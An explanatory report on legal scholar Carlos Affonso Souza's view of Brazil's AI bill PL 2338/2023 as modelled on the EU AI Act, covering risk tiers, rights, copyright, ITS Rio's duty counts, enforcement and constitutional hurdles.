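# Carlos Affonso Souza on the EU AI Act as a model for Brazil

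## Souza, Brazil's AI bills and the EU AI Act

Carlos Affonso Souza, a Brazilian law professor, has compared Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, with the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI, and has called for a Brazilian vision of AI. The Brazilian Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it is still pending. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Both texts are risk-based, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm.

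### Souza's work and the capacities in which he speaks

Souza teaches at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), where he earned a master's in private law in 2003 and a doctorate in 2009. He is a director of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), a Brazilian organisation that works on technology policy. He is also a visiting professor at the University of Ottawa Law School and an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and he writes a weekly column on law and technology for UOL, Brazil's largest online news outlet. These details come from Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), a study of AI laws and free expression in six jurisdictions, for which Souza wrote the chapter on Brazil.

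Souza was one of the main contributors to the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which grew largely out of a domestic debate that included an open online consultation. Its Article 19 shielded platforms from liability for what their users posted unless they had ignored a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that article partly unconstitutional. Before turning to AI, Congress also passed a general data protection law in 2018, the LGPD, which it modelled in part on the EU's GDPR.

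Souza has spoken about AI regulation in more than one capacity. On 26 October 2023 he joined a public hearing of the Senate's temporary committee on AI by video link, as one of ten invited speakers with up to ten minutes each. The transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), lists him as a consultant to Abranet (the Brazilian Internet Association), a trade group. A consultant at such a hearing argues the association's case. Souza may well agree with it, but what he told the senators counts as Abranet's position unless he has made the same point in his own name.

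Souza alone wrote the October 2025 chapter, in which he describes the Brazilian bill as "heavily inspired by the European-style precautionary model", with some peculiarities, such as a chapter of rights for people "affected by AI". He focuses on freedom of expression and warns that rules for high-risk systems could burden journalistic, artistic and political speech if legislators do not balance them properly. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi wrote the study's chapter on the European Union, so its judgements of European law are theirs.

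ITS Rio published reports in 2024 and 2025 that state its position as an institution. Souza is a director there, but that does not make him the author of the reports.

### What the EU AI Act regulates

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021. During negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

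The law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and bans those at the top. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
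- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces;
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

High-risk systems are one level down. The law allows them but gives them the heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the law. Those purposes include sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring, which can decide whether someone gets a loan. The same technology can therefore be high-risk in one use and have almost no duties attached in another.

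The third level, limited risk, imposes transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format. The law does not regulate the remaining systems, which carry minimal or no risk and, in the Commission's view, make up most AI.

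General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well because nobody can predict what customers will use them for. The law therefore regulates them separately and according to their capabilities. Their providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply. Unlike meeting an official technical standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has met the matching duty.

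Enforcement is split between national authorities in the member states, which supervise most AI systems, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models. Amendments made in 2026 gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the legislature's stated reasons for the amendments.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

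Under the original text, most duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both dates through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, one of a series of packages meant to simplify EU legislation. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first original deadline.

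The calendar now runs as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement of those already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
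| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The marking duty applied from 2 August 2026 to generative systems that reached the market on or after that date, while providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission treats the new ban on intimate images and child abuse material as one prohibited practice, while Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts two.

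The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. High-risk duties are broad, and companies need detailed standards to know how to comply. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and are still developing the rest.

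Because of the postponement, as of December 2026 no company has had to comply with the high-risk rules, the most demanding part of the European model. Brazilian legislators can study the text and the difficulties of preparing for it, but not how the rules work in practice. The Senate voted and Souza wrote his chapter before the Commission proposed the omnibus, so they were considering the 2024 version of the European law, with its original dates.

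### From PL 21/2020 to the Senate vote

Brazil's first major AI bill, PL 21/2020, took a much lighter approach, setting out principles and aims for AI but few specific duties. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2021, but in 2022 the Senate's president appointed a commission of jurists to prepare a substitute text. The commission's work led to PL 2338/2023, which creates rights for individuals and obligations for companies.

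Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, described this shift at the hearing Souza attended. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she divided the debate into two camps. One held that Brazil should adopt only principles for the time being, because it still lacked a well-defined AI strategy. The other wanted specific rules early, because they would steer how the technology develops. PL 21/2020 took the first approach and PL 2338/2023 the second. Mattiuzzo added that Brazilians usually took the European Union as their point of reference, and that the jurists' report made this explicit.

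Mattiuzzo supported the risk-based method. A law that covers every sector, from hospitals to banks, applies to systems that have little in common, so it makes sense for the duties to vary with what each system does. But she criticized the bill for applying the method inconsistently. The 2023 version gave people affected by an AI system the same rights whatever its level of risk, with no guidance on how to adapt those rights to trivial or dangerous systems. These rights have no European counterpart, and Mattiuzzo knew of no other country that had created specific rights of this kind.

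Another speaker, Patrícia Peck, president of the digital ethics institute iStart, agreed that Brazil needed legislation but wanted it to cover only the essentials. She doubted that one general law was the best place to start, saying that more than 21 countries had already regulated some aspect of AI and that many of them had begun with a limited part of the subject. She thought that working on particular fields, such as health or smart cars, would make it possible to assess risk more accurately than general wording could.

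The Senate kept to the general law. The text it passed on 10 December 2024 has three levels of risk, where the European law has four. In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Souza lists them as excessive risk (which the bill prohibits), high risk, and low or undefined risk. The prohibited group includes systems that exploit human vulnerabilities or score citizens on their social behaviour, and mass biometric surveillance of public spaces without strict judicial oversight. Systems for education, health and employment can fall into the high-risk group, for which the bill requires algorithmic impact assessments (documented studies of a system's likely effects on people's rights), human oversight and thorough documentation.

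The bill has separate provisions for general-purpose and generative AI, with stricter duties for models that pose what the bill calls "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Open-source developers get simpler rules during research, but once someone puts an open model to use, for example in a hospital, the ordinary duties for that use can apply. The bill would also create a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA), linking the data protection authority (ANPD) with sector regulators.

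### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Two years after the Senate's vote, PL 2338/2023 has still not become law. Its rapporteur in the Chamber, the deputy who studies the bill and drafts the version to be voted on, is Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party (PP) in Paraíba. His report was still unfinished in June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta also made progress depend on prior talks with the Senate. The condition makes sense because, under Brazil's constitution, a Senate bill that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate, where the senators could undo the deputies' changes.

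By mid-July, congressional leaders had postponed the vote until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, except for the strict requirements the Superior Electoral Court had imposed for the 2026 campaign, which applied immediately. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported on his plans.

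The clearest official statement of the bill's status is Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), dated 1 October. It reports that the Chamber was discussing the bill with 37 other proposals attached, so deputies consider them all together. A separate bill, PL 846/2026, would regulate the public sector's own use of AI. On 5 November, after the election, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described PL 2338/2023 as a bill before the Chamber that would require AI developers to pay rights holders. No vote had been reported by early December. Ribeiro's version may differ from the Senate's on any of these points, so comparisons with the EU AI Act, including Souza's, for now concern the text of December 2024.

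## How closely Brazil's bill follows the European law

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to explain why companies often follow EU rules even when they sell in countries with looser ones. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions in Bradford's theory:

- the EU market is large enough that companies want to sell there;
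- the EU has the capacity to write rules and enforce them;
- the rules are so strict that a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too;
- the target is inelastic, meaning that stricter rules do not much change demand for the product;
- companies cannot easily make one version of the product for the EU and another for everywhere else.

Under these conditions, a company that sells hiring software in both Paris and São Paulo may build a single version to the European standard. This is the de facto Brussels effect, and it requires no change in Brazilian law. In the de jure version, other countries bring their laws closer to the EU's, partly because companies that already comply lobby for it. Many people now use "Brussels effect" for any influence of EU law on foreign legislation, whether or not companies were involved. The EU AI Act also applies directly to providers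 outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Brazilian companies in that position must comply with the Act whatever Brazil's Congress decides.

The Brazilian debate is mostly about legislation, and Bradford's narrower theory explains the bill poorly. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, the commission of jurists delivered its final report in December 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a proposal and no company had to comply with it. The jurists borrowed the risk-based approach from a European draft. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, described this kind of influence at the 2023 Senate hearing. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he told the senators that Europeans might lack technological and military power but had an "absurd" capacity for moral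 imposition. He wanted legislators to keep Brazil's own ethical problems in mind.

Almada expects the EU AI Act to have less influence abroad than the GDPR, partly because of what he calls friction. He and Anca Radu have argued that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its AI law is not necessarily stricter than what other countries might pass, and a company could comply with it while breaking another country's law. Many countries also lack the expertise to apply the rules for high-risk systems. Almada also expects active resistance. Companies may lobby against the European rules or make separate products for the EU, and governments that want digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid those rules. South Korea's law and Japan's bill, for example, focus on innovation and leave out some of the stricter European requirements.

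Because the EU's powers are limited, its AI Act protects fundamental rights largely with the tools of product safety law, such as technical requirements and documentation. These tools are better suited to faulty lifts than to discrimination that builds up over thousands of small decisions, and a country that copies the Act can copy this weakness too. Brazil's Congress can legislate on rights directly, so it has no reason to accept the same constraint. Almada notes that the Brazilian bill tries to strengthen the fundamental-rights side of the European framework.

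### Souza's description of the bill

Souza's phrase "heavily inspired", from his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, refers to a precautionary model, which imposes duties before harm occurs. For example, such a model could require a hospital to assess a system's effects before using it. Souza does not compare the two laws article by article, and he names the EU AI Act only once, in the part on copyright.

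Souza also does not use the phrase to condemn the bill. His conclusion calls the Senate's vote a turning point and describes the approach as based on both rights and risk assessment. He also reports that critics find the definitions vague and the high-risk category too broad, and think regulators have too much discretion, which could lead to politically motivated enforcement. Labelling rules meant for malicious deepfakes might also cover parody, art or activism. Still, Souza thinks Brazil could "help set the tone for AI governance across the region". He evidently believes a law can have a European structure without being a mere copy.

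### Risk levels

The bill has no equivalent of the European limited-risk level, but it imposes many of the same transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling synthetic content. The prohibitions in the two texts also overlap. Souza's chapter points out that the Brazilian senators' text bans systems that facilitate the production or spread of child sexual abuse material. The EU added its own ban on generating such material later, in 2026.

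A system's risk level could also matter more in a Brazilian court than in a European one. Souza explains that under the bill, judges could use the risk level to decide whether strict liability applies, which would make a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault. They could also reverse the burden of proof when a system is so opaque that the injured person cannot reasonably be expected to prove the case. The EU AI Act leaves compensation to other laws.

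### The chapter of rights

Souza singles out the chapter on rights as the bill's peculiarity. In it, the jurists combined the European focus on risk with what the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describes as a Brazilian tradition of building regulation around individual and collective rights. At the Senate hearing, Marcela Mattiuzzo criticised the chapter's rights for applying regardless of the level of risk.

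Estela Aranha, then the Ministry of Justice's special adviser on digital rights, defended the chapter at the same hearing. She argued that the rights should be general, but that a company's obligations under them should increase with a system's effect on people. For instance, if an algorithm sets a platform worker's pay, the worker should be able to know how much a job will pay. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she also said that the EU could leave such rights out of its AI law because the GDPR already contained many of them, including human review, while Brazil did not have the same set of protections.

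This explains the difference well, though Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, already lets people request a review of automated decisions about them. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, thought the bill was too close to that law. She told the senators that it read like the LGPD's missing chapter, although AI is a much larger subject than data protection.

The Senate later addressed most of Mattiuzzo's objection by dividing the rights between two articles. ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a table of duties in the two laws, shows the division. Article 5 covers any AI system and gives people rights to prior information, privacy and data protection, and protection from discrimination. Article 6 covers only high-risk systems and adds rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human supervision. It also requires companies to implement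 those rights by effective and proportionate means, which gives at least some guidance on how to adapt them.

The division already existed in May 2024, when ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) listed prior information for any use and the three stronger rights for high-risk uses. In November the draft still had a right to human participation in decisions, which ITS Rio classed as applying to any system, but the 2025 table does not include it. Mattiuzzo's objection now applies only to Article 5, where the rights are general but less demanding.

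The European law has also changed since the hearing. Its final text includes one comparable right, in Article 86, to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Europeans still rely on the GDPR for human review and the chance to contest a decision. Those rights apply when a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing. If a machine rejects someone's loan application in Europe, that person may therefore have much the same protection as the Brazilian bill would give. The bill goes further when a person makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system, because the GDPR rights generally do not cover that case.

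### Generative AI and open models

Both the EU AI Act and Brazil's bill add duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The EU AI Act presumes that risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, while Brazil's bill defines it by the possible harm. The EU threshold is easier to apply, but the Brazilian definition could cover a small model that does a lot of damage.

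Many of the duties in Brazil's bill are similar to those in the European law. Souza's chapter lists risk assessment, documentation, lawful collection of data, a published summary of training data and labels on synthetic content. The bill would allow the label to go in the credits or metadata when a work is clearly fictional and unlikely to deceive anyone, and the European law also has a lighter disclosure rule for artistic and satirical deepfakes. The bill is more ambitious on energy because developers would have to reduce their consumption, while the EU mainly requires them to document it.

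The bill is less generous to open-source developers than the EU AI Act, since its simpler rules are for non-commercial work. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems even after release, unless they fall under its prohibitions, high-risk rules or transparency duties. It also exempts many open general-purpose models from part of the documentation requirements. Souza contrasts the federal bill with a law in the state of Goiás, which he calls Brazil's first comprehensive AI statute. Goiás requires its public bodies to prefer open-source AI unless they can give a technical reason not to, and offers smaller developers access to state computing infrastructure. Neither the EU AI Act nor the federal bill requires public bodies to prefer open-source AI.

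### Copyright

The bill departs most clearly from the European model on copyright. Souza writes that it follows the EU's risk-based framework in part but "goes further in mandating transparency for training data". The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The bill also requires developers to disclose which protected works they have used.

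A bigger difference is over permission and payment. EU copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, and the EU AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those reservations. The Brazilian bill's exception covers only non-commercial use by bodies such as research institutions, libraries and archives. Souza explains that commercial developers would need licences, openly available works or material that copyright does not protect. According to ITS Rio's summary, Article 65 would also require them to pay rights holders, who could negotiate individually or collectively. Those living abroad would qualify only if their country offered Brazilians equivalent protection.

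Souza doubts that the transparency rule is practical for models trained on huge amounts of web material. He also thinks that the narrow exception could hold back small companies and open-source projects, and that the Brazilian approach is conservative compared with those of Japan and the United States. Current law does not say whether training on protected works infringes copyright. In August 2025 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* sued OpenAI and asked for the destruction of GPT models that had incorporated its articles.

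### ITS Rio's count of duties

ITS Rio has tried to measure the difference between the two laws by counting the duties in each. Souza's chapter does not use this count. ITS Rio adapted its method from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, which had made a table of the duties in the EU AI Act, sorted by use (any use, high-risk use or generative AI) and by the six roles the Act recognises.

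For Brazil, ITS Rio reduced the roles to developer, deployer and distributor. It also added a fourth category of use, for duties that apply only to the public sector. According to the May 2024 version of the study, ITS Rio left the European list unchanged when it found Brazilian duties missing from the IAPP table. It calls the study preliminary and exploratory, and has revised it as the bill changed.

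| Version | Duties in the Brazilian bill | Duties in the EU AI Act | Brazilian duties for the public sector | EU duties with a Brazilian parallel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ITS Rio, 27 May 2024 | 58 | 39 | 10 | 14 |
| ITS Rio, 11 June 2024 | 69 | 39 | 14 | 13 |
| ITS Rio, 28 November 2024 | 56 | 39 | 12 | 13 |
| ITS Rio, 23 June 2025 | 68 | 43 | 14 | Not given |

ITS Rio has also cited a 2024 count of 57 duties against 39, but that count doesn't appear in any of these versions. The June 2024 version gives 69 Brazilian duties in one place and 56 in another.

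Some of the changes reflect new drafts. The June 2024 draft required companies to appoint someone responsible for AI governance in high-risk uses, and required developers of general-purpose AI to set up a quality management system. Neither duty is on the November list. Other changes come more from how ITS Rio counted. Its total for the European law rose from 39 to 43 between November 2024 and June 2025, although the EU had not amended the law.

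The 2025 version divides the 68 Brazilian duties into 14 for any use, 31 for high-risk systems, nine for generative AI and 14 for the public sector. Of the 68, 34 apply to all three roles. In the European list, 41 of the 43 duties apply to developers and 14 apply to distributors, the next most common role. ITS Rio concludes that the Brazilian approach is more "horizontal" because it more often gives the same duty to everyone in the supply chain.

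Most of the 34 shared duties come from two parts of the bill, with 13 in the chapter of rights and 14 in the public-sector rules. The technical duties in Article 18 are assigned much more specifically, with six for deployers, six for developers and one for distributors. All nine duties in the generative AI group apply only to developers.

### What the counts can show

The totals depend heavily on how the duties are divided. ITS Rio divides Article 18 into 13 duties, up from four in November 2024. Several are nearly the same duty assigned to two roles, since deployers and developers must each document their systems, test reliability, record the degree of human supervision and reduce discriminatory bias. A whole article of the EU AI Act, by contrast, often counts as one duty. Article 9, for instance, is a single item in the May 2024 table, though it requires a company to set up, carry out,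 document and maintain a risk management system.

Some entries are not duties in the ordinary sense. The November 2024 version counts the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. It also lists energy efficiency under Article 30 twice. The 2025 version turns the rights in Articles 5 to 9 into 13 duties. Many of the corresponding European rights are in the GDPR, so comparing only the two AI laws makes the Brazilian rules look heavier than they are against European law as a whole.

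Brazil's lead depends on categories that the two lists treat differently. Without the 13 entries for rights and the 14 for the public sector, the Brazilian total would fall from 68 to 41, two fewer than the European total. That comparison would not be fair either, because some European duties would also have to be removed.

Counting duties also gives each one the same weight. Six of the 14 public-sector duties come from Article 69, which requires public bodies to pursue aims such as accessibility and the promotion of Portuguese language and culture. Each of these counts as much as an algorithmic impact assessment, which could take a company months.

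ITS Rio also says that the bill has specific duties for the public sector, while the European law does not set them out in this way. The EU AI Act has no separate chapter on the subject, but it does contain such duties. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects of most listed high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. Most other private deployers have no such obligation. Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database, and Article 26 forbids them to use a system that its provider should have registered but has not. The IAPP table had no public-sector category for these rules.

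The Brazilian rules are still broader. They would require public bodies to publish preliminary assessments of high-risk systems, make those already in use comply with the law, and stop using any system whose risks they could not eliminate or reduce.

In November 2024, ITS Rio found a Brazilian parallel for only 13 of the 39 European duties. This count is a better measure of how closely the bill follows European law than the totals are. Souza's phrase "heavily inspired" refers to the general model rather than to individual duties, and ITS Rio also says that the two laws have a similar structure. A bill can borrow risk levels, prohibitions and impact assessments from another law but attach different duties to them.

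The figure is also probably too low. The November table gives no European parallel for the Brazilian duty to label synthetic content, although the EU AI Act has a similar duty. It also doesn't match the Brazilian duty to disclose protected works used in training with the European requirement for a summary of training content. The May version pairs the European right to an explanation with the Brazilian right to prior information, and leaves Brazil's right to an explanation without a match. ITS Rio dropped the column of parallels from the 2025 version, the only one of the four that covers the text the Senate passed.

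## Whether the European model fits Brazil's laws and institutions

### The "regulatory tree" argument

A legal transplant is a rule or model that one legal system takes from another. The legal historian Alan Watson popularised the term in the 1970s and thought that rules move easily between systems. Critics such as Pierre Legrand replied that a rule changes meaning when it operates among different laws, courts and habits. The LGPD is partly a transplant from the GDPR, and PL 2338/2023 could become another.

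The main sceptical argument comes from ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* ("Regulatory tree in the European Union"), published in September 2024. It names no authors, so the argument is ITS Rio's and not Souza's. It has three steps:

1. The EU AI Act works together with other EU laws on data, platforms, product safety and cybersecurity. The EU's digital strategy is the trunk of a tree, and each law is a branch that makes sense only alongside the others.
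2. Brazil does not have a comparable set of laws.
3. A country that imports the AI Act alone therefore mistakes a part for the whole, and its own law risks being incomplete and ineffective.

ITS Rio supports its claim about Europe by going through eleven EU laws, some more closely connected to the AI Act than others. The GDPR applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, so a company has to follow both laws. The Open Data Directive gives developers more public data to train on, but the AI Act would work without it.

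The AI Act is closely connected, for example, to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. If a social network of that size adds a large AI model that lets users generate images, the company must consider whether people could use it to flood the network with fake pictures of candidates. The AI Act has its own risk duties for the most capable models, but it presumes that the company has met the corresponding ones through its work under the DSA. If a significant risk appears that the DSA does not cover, such as the model helping people plan cyberattacks, the company must deal with it under the AI Act.

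ITS Rio attributes this arrangement to "Art. 118" of the AI Act, but the Act has only 113 articles. The passage is in recital 118. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves, so the connection is real but weaker than ITS Rio suggests.

If Brazil adopted only the AI rules, its law would cover the model but not the platform around it, including the systems that choose which posts people see. The Senate deliberately left this gap before its December 2024 vote, when it took social media algorithms off the high-risk list and deferred the regulation of online content to separate legislation.

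### Which supporting laws Brazil has

ITS Rio implies that Brazil lacks the other branches, but the LGPD is the only Brazilian statute it discusses. A broader look at Brazilian law gives a mixed picture.

| Area | EU laws on ITS Rio's list | Main Brazilian counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | GDPR, Data Act, Open Data Directive, Data Governance Act, Interoperable Europe Act | LGPD; access to information law of 2011 |
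| Consumer protection | General Product Safety Regulation and the directive it replaced | Consumer Defence Code of 1990 |
| Platforms and digital markets | DSA, Digital Markets Act | Marco Civil, as the Supreme Court now reads it; child-protection law of 2025; digital-markets bill |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity Act, NIS2 Directive | National policy set by decree in 2023; sector rules, for example for banks |

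The LGPD already applies to AI. In July 2024 the ANPD used it to order Meta to stop training AI models on Brazilian users' posts, and lifted the order the following month after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. But the LGPD's right to a review of automated decisions is weaker than the GDPR's, because the LGPD does not require a human reviewer. In 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved PL 6706/25, which would amend the Marco Civil to apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). For personal data, the bill would mostly confirm what the LGPD already requires.

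Consumer law is also well developed. The Consumer Defence Code makes suppliers liable for defective products and services even if they were not at fault, and lets judges reverse the burden of proof. Adriana Rollo, who spoke for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence (I2AI) at the 2023 Senate hearing, argued against new liability rules on the grounds that the code already protected consumers harmed by AI, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The code does less for people who are not consumers, such as a job applicant rejected by a company's software. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported in June that the Chamber's science and technology committee had also approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, including transparency, human review and audits for discrimination.

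The EU has dropped a liability law that ITS Rio expected it to adopt. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Brazil already has supporting laws on liability. Its AI bill leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code and other cases to the Civil Code, with some guidance for judges on risky or opaque systems.

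Platform law was the clearest gap in 2024, and Brazil has since filled part of it. Under the Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling, platforms can be liable if they ignore a private notice about unlawful content, although defamation cases still require a court order. The court presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful paid advertisements and for posts spread by bots. They are also liable if they systematically fail to prevent or remove the gravest content, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse. The ruling also requires annual transparency reports, but it created nothing like the DSA's cycle of risk assessments and independent audits.

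The child-protection law, Law 15.211/2025 or "ECA Digital", is closer to the DSA. It took effect in March 2026 and requires digital services to manage risks to children's health and safety if children are likely to use them. The ANPD enforces it. In September 2025 the government also sent Congress a digital-markets bill, PL 4675/2025, which would let the competition authority, Cade, impose special duties on the largest platforms, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does.

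ITS Rio's claim that Brazil lacks the supporting laws is therefore much stronger for platforms and cybersecurity than for data and consumer protection. An AI law can still be useful where a supporting law is missing. For example, a company doesn't need a law like the DSA to assess whether its hiring software discriminates. Gaps in other laws can also be a reason to put more into the AI bill, as Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice argued when she defended its chapter of rights at the hearing.

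### Souza's criticisms on behalf of Abranet

At the same hearing, Souza questioned whether the bill correctly described AI and the companies behind it. He was speaking for Abranet, which had more than 400 members, from internet providers to financial technology companies.

He began by telling the senators that AI is not a sector. Soon, he said, a company that did not use AI would seem as strange as one that was not on the internet, so calling a business "an AI company" would mean little. He wanted the law to treat AI as the norm, not an exception. The Senate's text partly does this by leaving much of the enforcement to existing sector regulators. But his point is not an argument against a general law, because if every sector is going to use AI, there is also a case for some rules that cover them all.

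Souza had a similar objection to the term "person affected by artificial intelligence systems". He said it makes routine contact with AI sound exceptional, when AI will affect everyone many times a day. He thought *titular* (data subject), the LGPD's term for the person whose data a company processes, was much more neutral. The Senate kept the language of affected persons. The objection also applies to the EU AI Act, which uses "affected person" in its article on the right to an explanation. The objection is mainly about wording, since a more neutral term would not by itself change who has the rights.

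His criticism of the roles was more practical. The 2023 version of the bill had only two, provider (*fornecedor*) and operator (*operador*), a structure close to the LGPD's controller and operator. Souza said that the LGPD's pair had worked well for personal data, but two roles seemed insufficient to cover everyone who develops, trains, customises, sells and maintains an AI system. He was especially concerned about foundation models such as GPT, Llama and Stable Diffusion, large models that other companies adapt for many purposes. For example, one company might build a model, another might adapt it to summarise medical records, and a hospital might use the result. With only two roles, it is hard to tell how much the first company must answer for what the second one did. Rollo added that "operator" already had a different meaning in the LGPD, so a company could be an operator under one law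 but not the other.

The Senate addressed most of this criticism. By mid-2024 the draft had three roles (developer, deployer and distributor), which also removed the conflict with the LGPD's terms. The text the Senate passed has separate duties for general-purpose models. It still has no specific role for a company that adapts someone else's model. Such a company could count as a developer, a deployer or both, depending on what it does. The EU AI Act has no such role either, but it settles some of these cases by making a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system take on the provider's duties.

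### The ANPD and the SIA

Senators and experts also discussed who should enforce the law. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired part of the hearing, thought no single agency could know every field where people use AI. He proposed a council of existing regulators. Cynthia Picolo, director of the research organisation Lapin, agreed that these regulators should keep their powers, but wanted a central body to coordinate them and prevent fragmentation.

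The SIA, the national system in the Senate's text, combines the two ideas. According to Brasil de Fato, sector regulators keep the main role, and the system has full powers only over activities that have no regulator. For example, the central bank could supervise a bank's credit-scoring model, while the ANPD could supervise a recruitment website. In its proposals on the bill, ANPD (2024) supported such a "hybrid" system and presented itself as the most suitable coordinator.

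*The Rise of AI Authorities?*, a study of AI oversight in Latin America by Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), reports that the ANPD had also objected to creating a separate AI regulator, because the new body's powers would overlap with its own. As coordinator, the ANPD would represent Brazil abroad on AI and work with the other regulators on binding rules on matters such as impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents.

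Saverino and colleagues doubt that so many bodies can enforce the law consistently. They expect conflicting decisions, overlapping powers and heavy bureaucracy, largely because EU member states have had these problems with the GDPR. Nobody has tested the SIA, but if the analogy holds, Brazil would share this weakness with the European system despite any differences between their institutions.

### Who may create the system

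Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose certain bills, including those that create public bodies. A senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, proposed PL 2338/2023. Because the bill gives new powers to the ANPD, it may have a *vício de iniciativa*, meaning that the wrong branch of government proposed it. *Brazil's AI Act*, an article by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, calls this a significant constitutional complication. The Supreme Court has held that the president's signature does not cure such a defect.

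The same problem arose with the LGPD. In 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the articles that would have created the ANPD, arguing that Congress could not propose them, and then created the authority himself by provisional measure. The rest of the law took effect without a working regulator.

Saverino and colleagues also question whether the constitution lets the federal government regulate AI through the ANPD. They think this may require another constitutional amendment, like the one Congress passed in 2022 to settle a similar question about data protection. This objection looks weaker, because the constitution already lets the federal government legislate on information technology.

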